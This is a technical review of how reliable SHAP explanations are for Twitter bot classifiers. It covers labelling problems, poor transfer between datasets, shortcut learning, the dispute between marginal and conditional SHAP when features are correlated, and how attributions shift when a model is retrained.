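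Even where account age matters, it may reflect platforms as much as bots. Twitter removes bots, so the ones that researchers find tend to be recent, and Arikkat and colleagues expect age to be useful for this reason. A bot that has escaped removal for eight years will look human by this measure. In the Indian data, 47.6% of the suspended accounts were created in the two months before the election, compared with 7.9% of normal accounts and 11.5% of restored ones. The model there probably learned to recognise a burst of registrations before that particular election.

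The studies broadly agree that accounts with many followers and list memberships look human. In Lopez-Joya and colleagues' model, high values of both features clearly lowered the bot score, but low values had a mixed effect. This makes sense, because plenty of ordinary people have few followers and aren't on anyone's list. It is therefore safer to infer that an account with many followers is human than that an account with few is a bot.

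List memberships had the largest effect in the US election model, but Yang and colleagues don't single them out in BotometerLite. The two teams used different labels, and the election model had many more features. Popular accounts also tend to have both more followers and more list memberships, so two equally accurate models can rank these two features differently. A difference in rank is therefore weak evidence that the bots differed.

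Having many friends, or adding them quickly, raised the score in BotometerLite, the US election model, the TwiBot-20 model and the Ukraine suspension model. But *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) describes 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts in which bots have far fewer friends than humans. Converting the averages back from logarithms gives about 18 friends for a typical bot and 400 for a typical human.

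These are raw averages, not SHAP values. The humans in that dataset are clearly unusual, since the same conversion gives a typical human about 9,800 followers and 46% of the humans are verified. People like that also follow many accounts. Bots in this dataset still follow more accounts relative to their own followers than humans do, which fits the other studies. The ratio of friends (accounts followed) to followers may therefore carry over between datasets better than the number of friends.

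The findings on screen names contradict each other more clearly. Long screen names raised the bot score in BotometerLite, but Kapoor and colleagues found that they indicated a normal account rather than a suspended one. The countries, periods and labels all differ, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference is responsible. A reviewer who had learned from the BotometerLite plot that an account with a long name is probably a bot would have been wrong about the Indian accounts.

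### Suspended accounts are not the same class as bots

Automation is only one reason a platform might suspend an account. Twitter also suspended accounts because they were hacked, abusive or impersonating someone, and it suspended some by mistake. It can suspend a person who spams by hand and leave a harmless bot that tweets the time running for years. SHAP values from a suspension model therefore show which features predict Twitter's decision, and some of those features may have little to do with whether software ran the account.

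Kapoor and colleagues infer too much from the low SHAP values of their tweet content features when they suggest that Twitter didn't base suspensions on content. These features measured emotion and sentiment. They didn't record whether a tweet contained a threat or a link to a scam, so a model couldn't directly use that information even if it was the reason for a suspension. SHAP also explained the researchers' model, not the process Twitter used to suspend accounts.

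In the Ukraine study, Shevtsov and colleagues looked at what suspended accounts had posted. The largest category was cryptocurrency giveaways and similar promotions, and an automated measure rated only 2.1% of the posts as toxic. This suggests that many of the suspended accounts were spammers. The team points out that the accounts' activity resembles that of automated accounts, but this doesn't establish that software ran them.

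One of that model's prominent features, a short period of activity, may be a result of suspension. The researchers measured activity over 21 days. An account that Twitter suspended on day five couldn't post after that, so its period of activity would look short regardless of what it had done before. A model that had to predict suspension in advance couldn't rely on this in the same way. If this is what happened, the SHAP value correctly shows that the model used the feature, but the feature is useless as a warning sign.

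The same study shows that some patterns stop being useful within weeks. The researchers trained their models on the first three weeks of the war and tested them on the next three. F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.75 for the model that combined all types of features, and from 0.86 to 0.79 for a model that used only profile features. For a model based on the text of posts, F1 fell from 0.83 to zero, meaning it didn't correctly flag a single suspended account. Explanations based on profile features seem likely to stay relevant for longer than those based on topics, though even the profile model got noticeably worse.

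### When the labels come from another detector

Labelling thousands of accounts by hand is slow, so researchers sometimes label them with an existing bot detector. The new model then learns to reproduce that detector's labels, and SHAP shows which features it uses to do so.

In the US election study, Shevtsov and colleagues labelled accounts using two detectors, Botometer and BotSentinel. They labelled an account as a bot if Botometer scored it above 4 out of 5 and BotSentinel above 75 out of 100, and as normal if the scores were below 1 and 25. They left out everything in between. They also counted 2,389 suspended accounts as bots, because Botometer couldn't check them. These accounts make up 52% of the bots in the study.

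This procedure kept 11,836 accounts out of 1.3 million, or about 0.9%. An AUC of 0.98 on such clear-cut cases is weak evidence of how well the model would sort the rest. When the team checked the accounts six months later, 85% of those labelled as bots were suspended or gone, compared with about 8% of the normal ones. This gives the labels some support, but Twitter had already suspended more than half of those bots when the team labelled them, so the check is less independent than it looks.

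Arikkat and colleagues relied on a single detector, Birdspotter, and labelled an account as a bot if its score was at least 0.95. They then manually reviewed the 1,722 of 19,493 test accounts on which their own model disagreed with Birdspotter. In 1,081 of these cases, Birdspotter had labelled the account as a bot and the new model had classified it as human. After review, they agreed with the new model in 1,049 of the 1,081.

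If the test set had the same share of bots as the whole dataset, it contained about 3,260 accounts labelled as bots, and the review overturned roughly a third of those labels. The true share of wrong labels could be lower, because the reviewers counted as human any accounts that no longer existed or that promoted events. It could also be higher, because nobody checked the accounts on which the two systems agreed.

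The new model's labels come entirely from Birdspotter's scores, and according to Arikkat and colleagues, Birdspotter doesn't use the retweet ratio. The ratio therefore can't have affected the labels directly. It must have helped the new model because it is correlated with something that Birdspotter does use. A reader who sees the retweet ratio near the top of the SHAP plot could easily conclude that retweeting is typical of bots, when the ratio is a proxy for part of Birdspotter's formula.

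Arikkat and colleagues also describe features as raising or lowering the model's "performance". But SHAP divides a wrong score among the features the same way it divides a correct one, so its values don't measure performance.

### The same classifier on other datasets

SHAP plots may describe the dataset a classifier was trained on rather than bots in general, because bot classifiers don't transfer reliably between datasets. Yang and colleagues trained random forests on one dataset at a time and tested them on each of the others. No dataset produced a classifier that worked well on all the rest, and some combinations had an AUC below 0.5.

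An AUC below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to give humans higher bot scores than it gives bots. Suppose it gives three bots scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 and three humans scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70. The bot has the higher score in only three of the nine possible bot-human pairs, so the AUC is 0.33. Reversing every prediction would raise it to 0.67. The classifier has learned a real pattern from its training data, but that pattern is reversed in the new data.

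This could happen if, for example, the bots in one dataset are fake followers that follow thousands of accounts, and the bots in another are automated news feeds that follow nobody. A classifier trained on the fake followers would treat a high friends count as suspicious. SHAP would show this correctly, but its plot would mislead readers about the news feeds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the contradictions they found may have arisen because the people who labelled the datasets used different methods and standards, and because twenty profile features capture only a small part of what an account does. More features might resolve some of the conflicts.

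The final version of BotometerLite was the best of 247 models, each trained on a different combination of datasets. Its results on four datasets that weren't part of its training data vary enormously:

| Dataset | How researchers found the bots | How they found the humans | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| botwiki-verified | an online archive of self-declared bots | verified accounts | 0.99 |
| midterm-18 | suspiciously similar creation and posting times | hand-picked people discussing the 2018 US midterms | 0.99 |
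| gilani-17 | four students labelled a sample of accounts | same sample | 0.68 |
| cresci-rtbust | researchers labelled accounts from a collection of Italian retweets | same collection | 0.60 |

The model performed almost perfectly where the bots and humans came from different sources or where researchers identified them in different ways. It performed badly where people labeled accounts from a single pool as bots or humans, which is much closer to a reviewer's job.

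Mislabeled accounts may also explain part of the gap, since accounts from a single pool are harder to label. But they can't explain all of it. When Yang and colleagues trained new models on the two difficult datasets, cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of a dataset and testing on the rest) gave AUCs of 0.84 for gilani-17 and 0.87 for cresci-rtbust. So the twenty features contain useful information about those accounts, but BotometerLite had learned the wrong rules for using it. A SHAP plot of a model trained on cresci-rtbust might look quite different from the published one.

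The two scores of 0.99 are also slightly inflated, because the team chose among the 247 models using results on these four datasets. More training data did not solve the problem either. A model trained on all eight candidate datasets did worse than the chosen one on all four tests, with an AUC of 0.83 on midterm-18 and 0.57 on cresci-rtbust.

Shevtsov and colleagues found the same difficulty in the other direction when they trained models on the public datasets and applied them to their US election accounts. The two best models reached AUCs of only 0.609 and 0.618, while the model trained directly on election accounts reached 0.98. That model also used 228 features and the others only twenty, so the change of dataset probably does not explain the whole difference.

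Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation of their SHAP plot depends on the model's training data, and these results make that caveat as important as the plot itself.

### How a correct explanation can expose a shortcut

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest reason to doubt that a highly accurate classifier has learned what distinguishes bots from humans. The researchers trained very small decision trees on a few features, and these came close to the best published results on most of the available Twitter datasets. Classifiers trained on the datasets did poorly on data from elsewhere, even when trained on several datasets combined. The researchers concluded that predictions depend heavily on how each dataset's creators collected and labelled the accounts, and not on fundamental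 differences between bots and humans.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A researcher buys 1,000 fake followers, labels them as bots, and uses 1,000 celebrities as the humans. In this dataset, 980 of the bots and 20 of the celebrities have fewer than 1,000 followers. A classifier that checks only whether an account has fewer than 1,000 followers gives it a score of 0.98 if it does and 0.02 if it doesn't. It classifies 98% of the accounts correctly.

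Now take a real person with 150 followers. The baseline is 0.50, because half the accounts in the dataset fall on each side of the threshold, and the person's score is 0.98. There is only one feature, so its SHAP value is

$$\phi_{\text{followers}} = 0.98 - 0.50 = 0.48$$

This attribution is correct, because the person's high score comes entirely from their follower count. But the score is misleading as a measure of whether an account is a bot, because the classifier actually detects people who aren't celebrities. If 90% of ordinary users have fewer than 1,000 followers, it will flag 90% of them, each with an accurate explanation.

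BotometerLite is far more sophisticated than this, but its training data has a similar imbalance. Celebrities account for 5,918 of its 10,557 human accounts, or 56%, and a single dataset of spambots and fake followers supplies 88% of the bots. The SHAP plot shows that verification and large followings lower the bot score, possibly because the model has learned to recognize celebrities. Yang and colleagues partly guarded against this in their tests by setting the verified flag to "false" for the verified accounts they used as humans. This kept the model from relying on the flag, but they couldn't remove the other ways in which celebrities' profiles are unusual.

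SHAP is useful here because the 98% accuracy in the invented example gives no reason to worry. Someone who saw that the model relied only on follower count could ask where the accounts came from, then remove the celebrities and retrain the model, or test it on ordinary users. This reliance is obvious without SHAP when the model has one feature, but it is hard to see in a forest of 100 large trees.

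SHAP alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a genuine sign of automation, because the two look the same on the plot. Recognising a shortcut requires knowing how the dataset was built, and confirming it requires a further test. Yang and colleagues did both with account age before leaving it out of BotometerLite.

Lopez-Joya and colleagues similarly used SHAP to look for patterns in their model's mistakes. The model wrongly flagged 165 of 543 humans (30%) and missed 50 of 640 bots (8%). They computed SHAP values for all 215 misclassified accounts and grouped those with similar explanations. Five groups covered 86% of the errors.

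In one group, the average number of links per tweet had pushed every account towards "bot". The two accounts the team examined from this group had posted only two and three tweets, so a single link could change the average drastically. Another group contained only humans whose frequent mentions and hashtags had raised their scores, and the example from this group was a journalist and activist. One of the missed bots covered sports events in plain text without any links.

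Based on these findings, the team proposes requiring a minimum number of posts before relying on averages, and adding more examples of unusual humans, such as streamers and actors, to the training data. They haven't shown that either change would improve the model. They also struggled to classify some accounts themselves, including meme and political accounts that might have been automated at some point, so some of the model's "mistakes" may be errors in the labels.

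### Accounts run by language models

All of these SHAP studies use data from before late 2022 or from benchmarks of that era, when most bots relied on templates or copied text. A language model can now write varied and fluent posts for almost nothing, so features based on writing style may have lost much of their value. It can't change an account's creation date or directly give the account a history of real followers. Profile features have therefore plausibly held up better, and Katyal argues in a preprint that they have.

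Katyal trained two random forests on the 2,432 accounts described above. One used 24 features of an account's profile and history and had an AUC of 0.977. The other used 12 features of the account's text and had an AUC of 0.830. Katyal then simulated a bot operator who uses a language model to rewrite posts. On the accounts in this test, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the other classifier's results barely changed.

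The simulation altered only the text, so the profile classifier's result was inevitable and doesn't show that profile features work on accounts run by language models. A program rather than a language model rewrote the text, limiting the number of links, hashtags and mentions and tidying up capital letters and punctuation. Katyal acknowledges that a real model would also change the wording and topics. The accounts are also old, and the study counts their ages up to January 2018, almost five years before the release of ChatGPT. With 46% of the humans verified, the AUC of 0.977 may also be due in large part to how the accounts were chosen.

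*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, a review of the field, recommends using SHAP to find the features that matter most for detecting bots. This would be worth doing on a reliable sample of accounts known to be run by language models. SHAP would only show which features distinguished older bots if it were applied to a classifier trained on older data. Katyal notes that the assumption that operators can't fake an account's history also has limits. Operators can let an account age before using it, steal one from a real person, or buy an old one, and a stolen or bought account may come with years of genuine history.

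## What happens to SHAP values when account features are correlated?

When two features carry much the same information, SHAP may give all the credit to one or split it between both, depending on how the software fills in unknown features. Bot classifiers are especially prone to this because many account features are functions of one another. Marginal and conditional SHAP, which fill in unknown features differently, can therefore produce quite different charts for the same account and classifier without either being wrong.

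### Accounts that can't exist

BotometerLite's inputs include five counts, the five matching hourly rates and the ratio of followers to friends. Yang and colleagues left out account age, but dividing any count by its rate recovers it, and for a real account all five divisions give the same age. These eleven features therefore contain only six independent numbers, the five counts and the age.

Marginal SHAP ignores this when it fills in unknown features. Suppose it keeps an account's 50,000 tweets and takes a tweet rate of 0.01 an hour from a quiet background account. The hybrid's age would be

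$$\frac{50{,}000 \text{ tweets}}{0.01 \text{ tweets per hour}} = 5{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 570 \text{ years}$$

Other hybrids have 35 followers, 2,100 friends and a follower-friend ratio of 20, or a five-character screen name that contains eight digits.

Such contradictions occur in most cases. If we add BotometerLite's features in a random order and stop at a random stage, the number of known counts and rates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Barring coincidences, the ten values imply the same account age only if they all come from the same account, which means that the number is 0 or 10. In the other nine of the eleven cases, or 82%, the classifier is scoring accounts with inconsistent values.

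The classifier still returns a score for such an account, but its training data contained none like it, so training would not have corrected an unreasonable score. *shapr* (2025) objects to marginal SHAP for this reason. Suppose, for example, that half of all accounts have both a high friends count and a high friends growth rate, and the other half have neither. One classifier gives a score of 1 to any account with a high growth rate and 0 to the rest. Another gives a score of 1 only if both features are high. The two classifiers agree about every real account. But for an account with both features high, marginal SHAP gives the growth rate 0.50 and the count 0 under the first classifier, and gives each feature 0.25 under the second. The difference comes entirely from how the classifiers score accounts with a high growth rate and a low count, which don't exist in this example.

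Conditional SHAP fills in a missing feature only with values from accounts whose known features resemble those of the account being explained. It gives both features a SHAP value of 0.25 under either classifier.

### A model that ignores one feature

The difference is easiest to derive for a model that uses only one of two correlated features. Let $x_1$ be an account's friends growth rate and $x_2$ its friends count, both rescaled to a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with correlation $r$. The model's output is $f = x_1$, so it never uses the friends count.

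| Known features | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $0$ | $r x_2$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The versions differ only when $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ isn't. Marginal SHAP averages the growth rate over all accounts and gets 0. Conditional SHAP averages it over accounts with the same friends count, which gives $r x_2$ for standard normal features.

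With two features there are only two orders, so each SHAP value is the average of two gains. In the marginal version, $x_1$ adds $x_1$ in both orders and $x_2$ adds nothing in either, so the values are $(x_1, 0)$. In the conditional version,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - r x_2) = x_1 - \tfrac{r x_2}{2}$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(r x_2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_1) = \tfrac{r x_2}{2}$$

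If two features have a correlation of 0.9 and an account is two standard deviations above average on both, marginal SHAP assigns 2 to the first feature and 0 to the second, while conditional SHAP assigns them 1.1 and 0.9.

The first result shows that the output would still be 2 whatever the friends count was, as long as the growth rate stayed the same. The second shows that the friends count is informative about the output. Someone who knew only the count would expect an output of 1.8, and the count gets credit for half of that. Both results add up to 2 and apply Shapley's formula correctly, but to different value functions.

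A reviewer could misread either pair of values. After seeing (1.1, 0.9), they might think the model uses the friends count. After seeing (2, 0), they might think accounts with this many friends are no more likely than others to get a high output.

Conditional SHAP gives an even stranger result for an old account that has gathered many friends slowly. If $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, the output is exactly average and marginal SHAP gives zero to both features. Conditional SHAP gives −0.9 to the growth rate and +0.9 to the friends count. These values make sense as changes in the expected output, because knowing only the friends count raises it and then learning the growth rate brings it back to average. But the reviewer sees a long red bar for the friends count, which the model never uses.

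Correlation also blurs the difference between features the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, explain the output of a model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ when all three features equal 1. Marginal SHAP gives values of 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.99 and the first is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2.495 and 2.505. The third feature's coefficient is 1.5 times the second's, but their conditional values are nearly equal.

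### Which version is right?

The dispute started with the original SHAP paper, in which Lundberg and Lee defined the value function as a conditional expectation but estimated it by assuming that features are independent. That assumption turns it into a marginal expectation.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat this shortcut as an error to fix. They point out that real features are rarely independent, and warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong even for a simple linear model. They also favor the conditional version because, when only some of an account's features are known, the conditional expectation predicts the model's output with the smallest expected squared error.

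Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the shortcut was right and the definition was wrong. They distinguish an account's real properties from the numbers fed into a classifier. An account with more friends tends to differ in other ways too, but anyone can change the friend count in the input and leave every other input alone. They conclude that, to measure how the friend count affects the output, the unknown inputs should vary as they normally do, without being adjusted to fit the known ones. This requires no theory about how account features influence one another, because the only causal claim is that the inputs determine the output.

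Both sides also ran experiments, but these don't settle much because each side measured errors against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone sensor data. They defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal SHAP came closer to this, but for a linear model that formula is the same as marginal SHAP. Aas and colleagues found that their method approximated the "true Shapley values" more accurately, but they had defined those as the conditional values.

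More recent papers often favour the conditional version. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises marginal methods for emphasising a model's algebra over the statistical structure. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) repeats an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version has become standard. That seems overstated, since the survey by Chen and colleagues found both versions in common use and recommended each for a different purpose. *shapr* isn't independent support either, because it describes software that began as Aas and colleagues' own implementation.

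The uniqueness proof for Shapley values doesn't settle which version of SHAP to use, because it holds for any value function. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) objects to the conditional version mainly because it gives credit to features the model doesn't use. In the paper's example, a linear model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients used only three of ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero values to the other seven as well. In an audit for discrimination, this could make a model look as if it used a forbidden feature when it didn't.

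Some researchers prefer to fill in unknown features from a single reference case, which for a bot classifier could be a typical human account. The person asking for the explanation can choose a reference that suits their question. For example, if the reference matches the flagged account on everything its owner can't change, only changeable features get credit. However, there is often no obvious choice of reference, and mixing its features with the flagged account's can still produce an impossible account.

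Most usefully, Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP based on what the explanation is for. They describe marginal SHAP as "true to the model" and conditional SHAP as "true to the data", and support the recommendation with two experiments.

The first experiment used a model that predicts whether borrowers on the site LendingClub will default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, then set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because conditional SHAP sometimes gave high ranks to features that had little direct effect on the model's output. This result was close to inevitable, since a feature's marginal SHAP value in a linear model is exactly how much the output changes when you set that feature to its average.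 It still matters in practice, because changing an input that the model doesn't use won't change the prediction.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. When they ranked genes by average absolute SHAP value, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. If the Lasso had picked the wrong gene from a group, conditional SHAP gave some of the credit to the right one.

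A reviewer who wants to know which inputs produced an account's score should therefore prefer marginal SHAP. A researcher who wants to know how bots differ from humans has more use for conditional SHAP, as in the gene example. But conditional SHAP is "true to the data" only in the sense that it reflects the particular dataset. If the humans in that dataset are mostly celebrities, conditional SHAP will spread credit among the many features celebrities share. Only experiments with reviewers can show which version leads them to better decisions.

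Conditional SHAP can credit features that the model doesn't use, and this can be helpful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. When they included the index in the explanation, it received substantial credit because it is correlated with features that the model did use. The developers of BotometerLite could do the same with account age, which they deliberately removed, to see how closely the scores still track it. However, adding a feature to the explanation shrinks the other features' values, so the chart depends partly on which features somebody chose to list.

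### TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode

Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't fit either definition. It accounts for a correlation between two features only when the tree splits on the feature whose value is known before the one being averaged out.

The invented tree from earlier tests for fast following first, then gives fast accounts a score of 0.90 if they have fewer than 50 followers and 0.30 otherwise. As before, 50% of all accounts and 80% of fast accounts have fewer than 50 followers. We also assume that slow accounts always score 0.10 and that 25% of accounts are fast.

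If all that is known is that an account is fast, the software returns the 0.78 calculated earlier, which is the correct conditional expectation. If all that is known is that the account has few followers, the software reaches the test for speed first and weights the fast and slow branches 25% and 75%, their shares of all accounts. This gives 0.30, the same as the marginal version. The correct conditional expectation is 0.42, because 40% of accounts with few followers are fast.

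For a fast account with few followers, the score is 0.90 and the baseline is 0.27. The methods divide the difference of 0.63 as follows:

| Method | Fast following | Few followers |
|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0.465 | 0.165 |
| conditional | 0.495 | 0.135 |
| path-dependent, tree tests speed first | 0.555 | 0.075 |
| path-dependent, tree tests followers first | 0.405 | 0.225 |

For any possible account, the two trees in the last two rows produce the same score. Their path-dependent values still differ, and neither pair lies between the marginal and conditional values. SHAP averages over feature orders so that the order of tests in a tree won't matter, but in path-dependent mode that order affects the value function itself.

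In a forest of 100 trees that test features in different orders, some of these distortions may cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed. Aas and colleagues warn that the method can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent. The method's assumptions are also hard to identify. Sundararajan and Najmi had to ask Scott Lundberg, who replied by email that the features are taken to follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

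Yang and colleagues cite the 2018 TreeSHAP paper for BotometerLite's summary plot, which suggests they used the path-dependent mode, but they don't say which mode they ran. Janzing and colleagues report that the software had changed to the marginal version by November 2019. The choice of mode probably doesn't affect the directions in the plot, but it might affect the order in which the plot ranks a count and its matching rate.

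### Dropping or grouping features

The most direct remedy is to retrain the classifier without the overlapping features. A developer could keep BotometerLite's five rates and drop the five counts. The classifier could then no longer recover an account's age by combining a count with its rate, which may be an advantage, given why Yang and colleagues left age out. But it would also lose information that helps distinguish an account that has tweeted 50 times in two days from one that has tweeted at the same rate for ten years. The new classifier would need to be tested again on unseen datasets, and this remedy doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier they can't retrain.

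Another option is to train a model that uses several correlated features instead of relying on one. In the gene experiment, the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that tends to spread weight over a correlated group. Marginal SHAP then found the true genes about as well as conditional SHAP had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, compared with six hours for the main step of the conditional calculation. A random forest does something similar, because a tree may use the friends count when the friends growth rate isn't among the features available at a split.

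Grouping leaves the classifier alone and changes only the explanation. It treats several related features as one player in Shapley's game, as in *groupShapley* (2021). When a group is known, the software keeps all of its features, and when it is unknown, the software takes all of them from the same background account. BotometerLite's twenty features could form nine groups:

| Group | Features | What links them |
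|---|---|---|
| Tweeting | tweets posted, tweets per hour | account age |
| Likes | favourites count, favourites growth rate | account age |
| Lists | list memberships, their growth rate | account age |
| Followers and friends | both counts, both growth rates, their ratio | account age and the ratio |
| Screen name | length, digits, likelihood | same text |
| Display name | length, digits | same text |
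| Description | length | – |
| Profile design | default design, background image | settings for appearance |
| Verification | verified flag | – |

The calculation can no longer combine 50,000 tweets with a rate of 0.01 tweets an hour, because the count and the rate always come from the same account. It also needs far fewer classifier runs to give exact values. Nine groups form 512 sets, so with 100 background accounts the classifier runs 51,200 times instead of about 105 million.

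In the two-feature example, grouping the features removes the difference between the marginal and conditional values, since the group gets a value of 2 in both versions. The two versions agree whenever the groups are independent of one another, however strongly the features within each group are correlated.

A simpler method is to calculate ordinary SHAP values and add them up within each group, but this leaves the impossible accounts in the calculation and can give different totals. For the worked account with a score of 0.80, adding the values for friends growth rate and followers count gives 0.492, leaving 0.108 for digits in the screen name. Treating the first two features as one player gives 0.475 and 0.125 instead. The totals differ because part of the score depends on all three features together. Ordinary SHAP gives the pair two-thirds of that part, while the grouped calculation gives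 it half.

Grouping also has drawbacks. If a high followers count contributes −0.12 and a high friends count +0.14, the group's bar could be close to 0.02, and a reviewer would miss two strong, opposing signals. Someone also has to choose the groups. Popular accounts tend to have many followers, many list memberships and a verified badge, which is a reason to group those features even though no formula connects them.

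The nine groups don't remove every contradiction either, because account age links the first four. If tweeting comes from one account and likes from another, the two rates imply different ages. By the same reasoning as before, such mismatches occur at 60% of stages, compared with 82% without groups. Merging the four groups would fix this, but the reviewer would then see a single bar for eleven of the twenty features and learn little more than that the account's activity and audience look suspicious.

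### Staying among plausible accounts

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible accounts by using only combinations of feature values that real accounts can have, known as the data manifold. This is difficult because the software has to estimate which values are likely given which others, for a vast number of feature sets.

The obvious method, looking for background accounts that match the known features exactly, fails when the features take many different values. If no other account has exactly 35 followers, a growth rate of 6.25 friends an hour or eight digits in its name, then the first feature to become known identifies the account and is credited with the whole difference between the score and the baseline. Averaged over all orders, the three features of the worked account would get 0.20 each, regardless of how the classifier used them. Sundararajan and Najmi describe this problem and try accepting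 near matches, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The attributions changed with the width of the window, and there was no clear way to choose the width.

A second method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which provides a formula for the missing values. Yes/no flags don't fit this assumption. Taking logarithms helps with skewed counts, but the log of the follower-friend ratio then exactly equals log followers minus log friends. The usual formula inverts a matrix, and exact relationships like this make the inversion impossible, so the analyst has to drop features or alter the formula first.

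In their survey, Chen and colleagues consider flexible models more promising. A generative model learns to produce realistic values for the missing features. A surrogate model learns to predict the classifier's score directly from whichever features are known, and it needs only one run per feature set. Both methods require training and tuning an extra neural network, and its errors are hard to detect because the true conditional expectations are unknown. This is a particular worry for bot detection because flagged accounts often have unusual combinations of features, so the extra model has few similar accounts to learn from in the cases that reviewers see.

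### Using what causes what

Causal variants of SHAP account for why features are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) bases each value on how the prediction would change if a feature changed in the real world and affected other features in turn. The method can also separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. Asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal, instead use only the orders of adding features in which causes come before their effects.

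Causal and asymmetric Shapley values depend heavily on the direction of cause and effect. Take the model $f = x_1$ again, with both features at 2 and a correlation of 0.9. If the friends count influences the growth rate, causal Shapley values are 1.1 for the growth rate and 0.9 for the friends count, the same as the conditional ones. Asymmetric values are 0.2 and 1.8, because the friends count always comes first and is credited with everything it predicts. If the growth rate influences the friends count instead, both methods give 2 and 0, the same as marginal SHAP, even though the model, the account and the correlation are unchanged.

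The survey's main objection to these methods is that researchers rarely know the causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. For bot classifiers, they know part of the graph for certain because they calculate the rates and ratios themselves, but they have to guess the rest. For instance, following many accounts may bring in followers who follow back, or popular people may both follow more accounts and have more followers.

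A simpler remedy uses only the known part. Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of underlying independent factors. BotometerLite already partly does this, because all twenty of its features come from twelve items of profile data: the account's age, five counts, three pieces of text and three yes/no flags. The software could treat these twelve items as the players, take the unknown ones from a background account, and recalculate all the rates, ratios and name features before each run of the classifier. Twelve items form 4,096 sets, so with 100 background accounts this takes about 410,000 runs for each account explained. Standard TreeSHAP wouldn't work, because the items aren't the classifier's direct inputs.

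Every hybrid would then have a single, consistent age. Some would still be implausible, such as a two-week-old account with 50,000 tweets, or about 149 tweets an hour. Account age would rightly get its own bar even though the classifier doesn't take it as an input, because a different age would change all five rates. A reviewer could also check most of the bars against the account's profile page, which they can't do with a bar labelled "favourites growth rate".

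## Does the explanation survive retraining and other arbitrary choices?

A SHAP chart can change a lot when a developer retrains the classifier, even if accuracy stays the same. It can also change with the sample of background accounts and how the developer codes the features. Two equally accurate versions of a classifier may therefore give an account the same score but different SHAP explanations.

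Suppose the training accounts are all about the same age, so that friends growth rate ($x_1$) and friends count ($x_2$) are near-duplicates when both are scaled to average zero. One training run produces a model that outputs $x_1$, and another produces one that outputs $x_2$. The two models agree almost perfectly on accounts like these, so they are about equally accurate. For an account with both features at 2, marginal SHAP gives (2, 0) for the first model and (0, 2) for the second, and each explanation is correct for its own model. If the correlation is 0.99, conditional SHAP would change far less, from (1.01, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.01), but the features' ranking would still reverse.

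Training runs can differ like this because random forests use random sampling, as boosting software often does. When two features are about equally useful, the random sampling determines which one a tree tests.

### Why no single ranking fits every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a global ranking of features can't meet all of these requirements if equally good models disagree:

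- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every equally good model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" has nothing to do with additivity here, although other researchers sometimes use the word that way.

Suppose the growth rate matters more than the friends count in one good model and less in another. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say the growth rate. If the ranking is stable, the growth rate also ranks higher for the second model, but a faithful ranking would put the friends count higher there. The ranking therefore can't be complete, stable and faithful at once.

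The theorem is less surprising than the word "impossibility" suggests. It assumes that good models disagree, and it follows that no single fixed order can match them all. Caraker and colleagues concede in an appendix that this part is close to trivial. The proof also works for any attribution method, not just SHAP. It would be more useful to know how often real models disagree, and by how much.

For gradient-boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues offer an idealised answer. The feature that the first tree happens to test gets a head start, because each later tree corrects what the earlier ones left over. If two features have correlation $r$, then once the model has used the first, only a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the second one's variance is new information. The team assumes that with $T$ trees the two features end up with

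$$\frac{T}{2-r^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{(1-r^2)\,T}{2-r^2}$$

splits, and that a feature's attribution is proportional to its number of splits. The ratio between the attributions is then

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

At $r = 0.9$, 100 trees would split about 84 times on one feature and 16 times on the other, a ratio of about 5.3. Another training run could produce the same imbalance with the features swapped.

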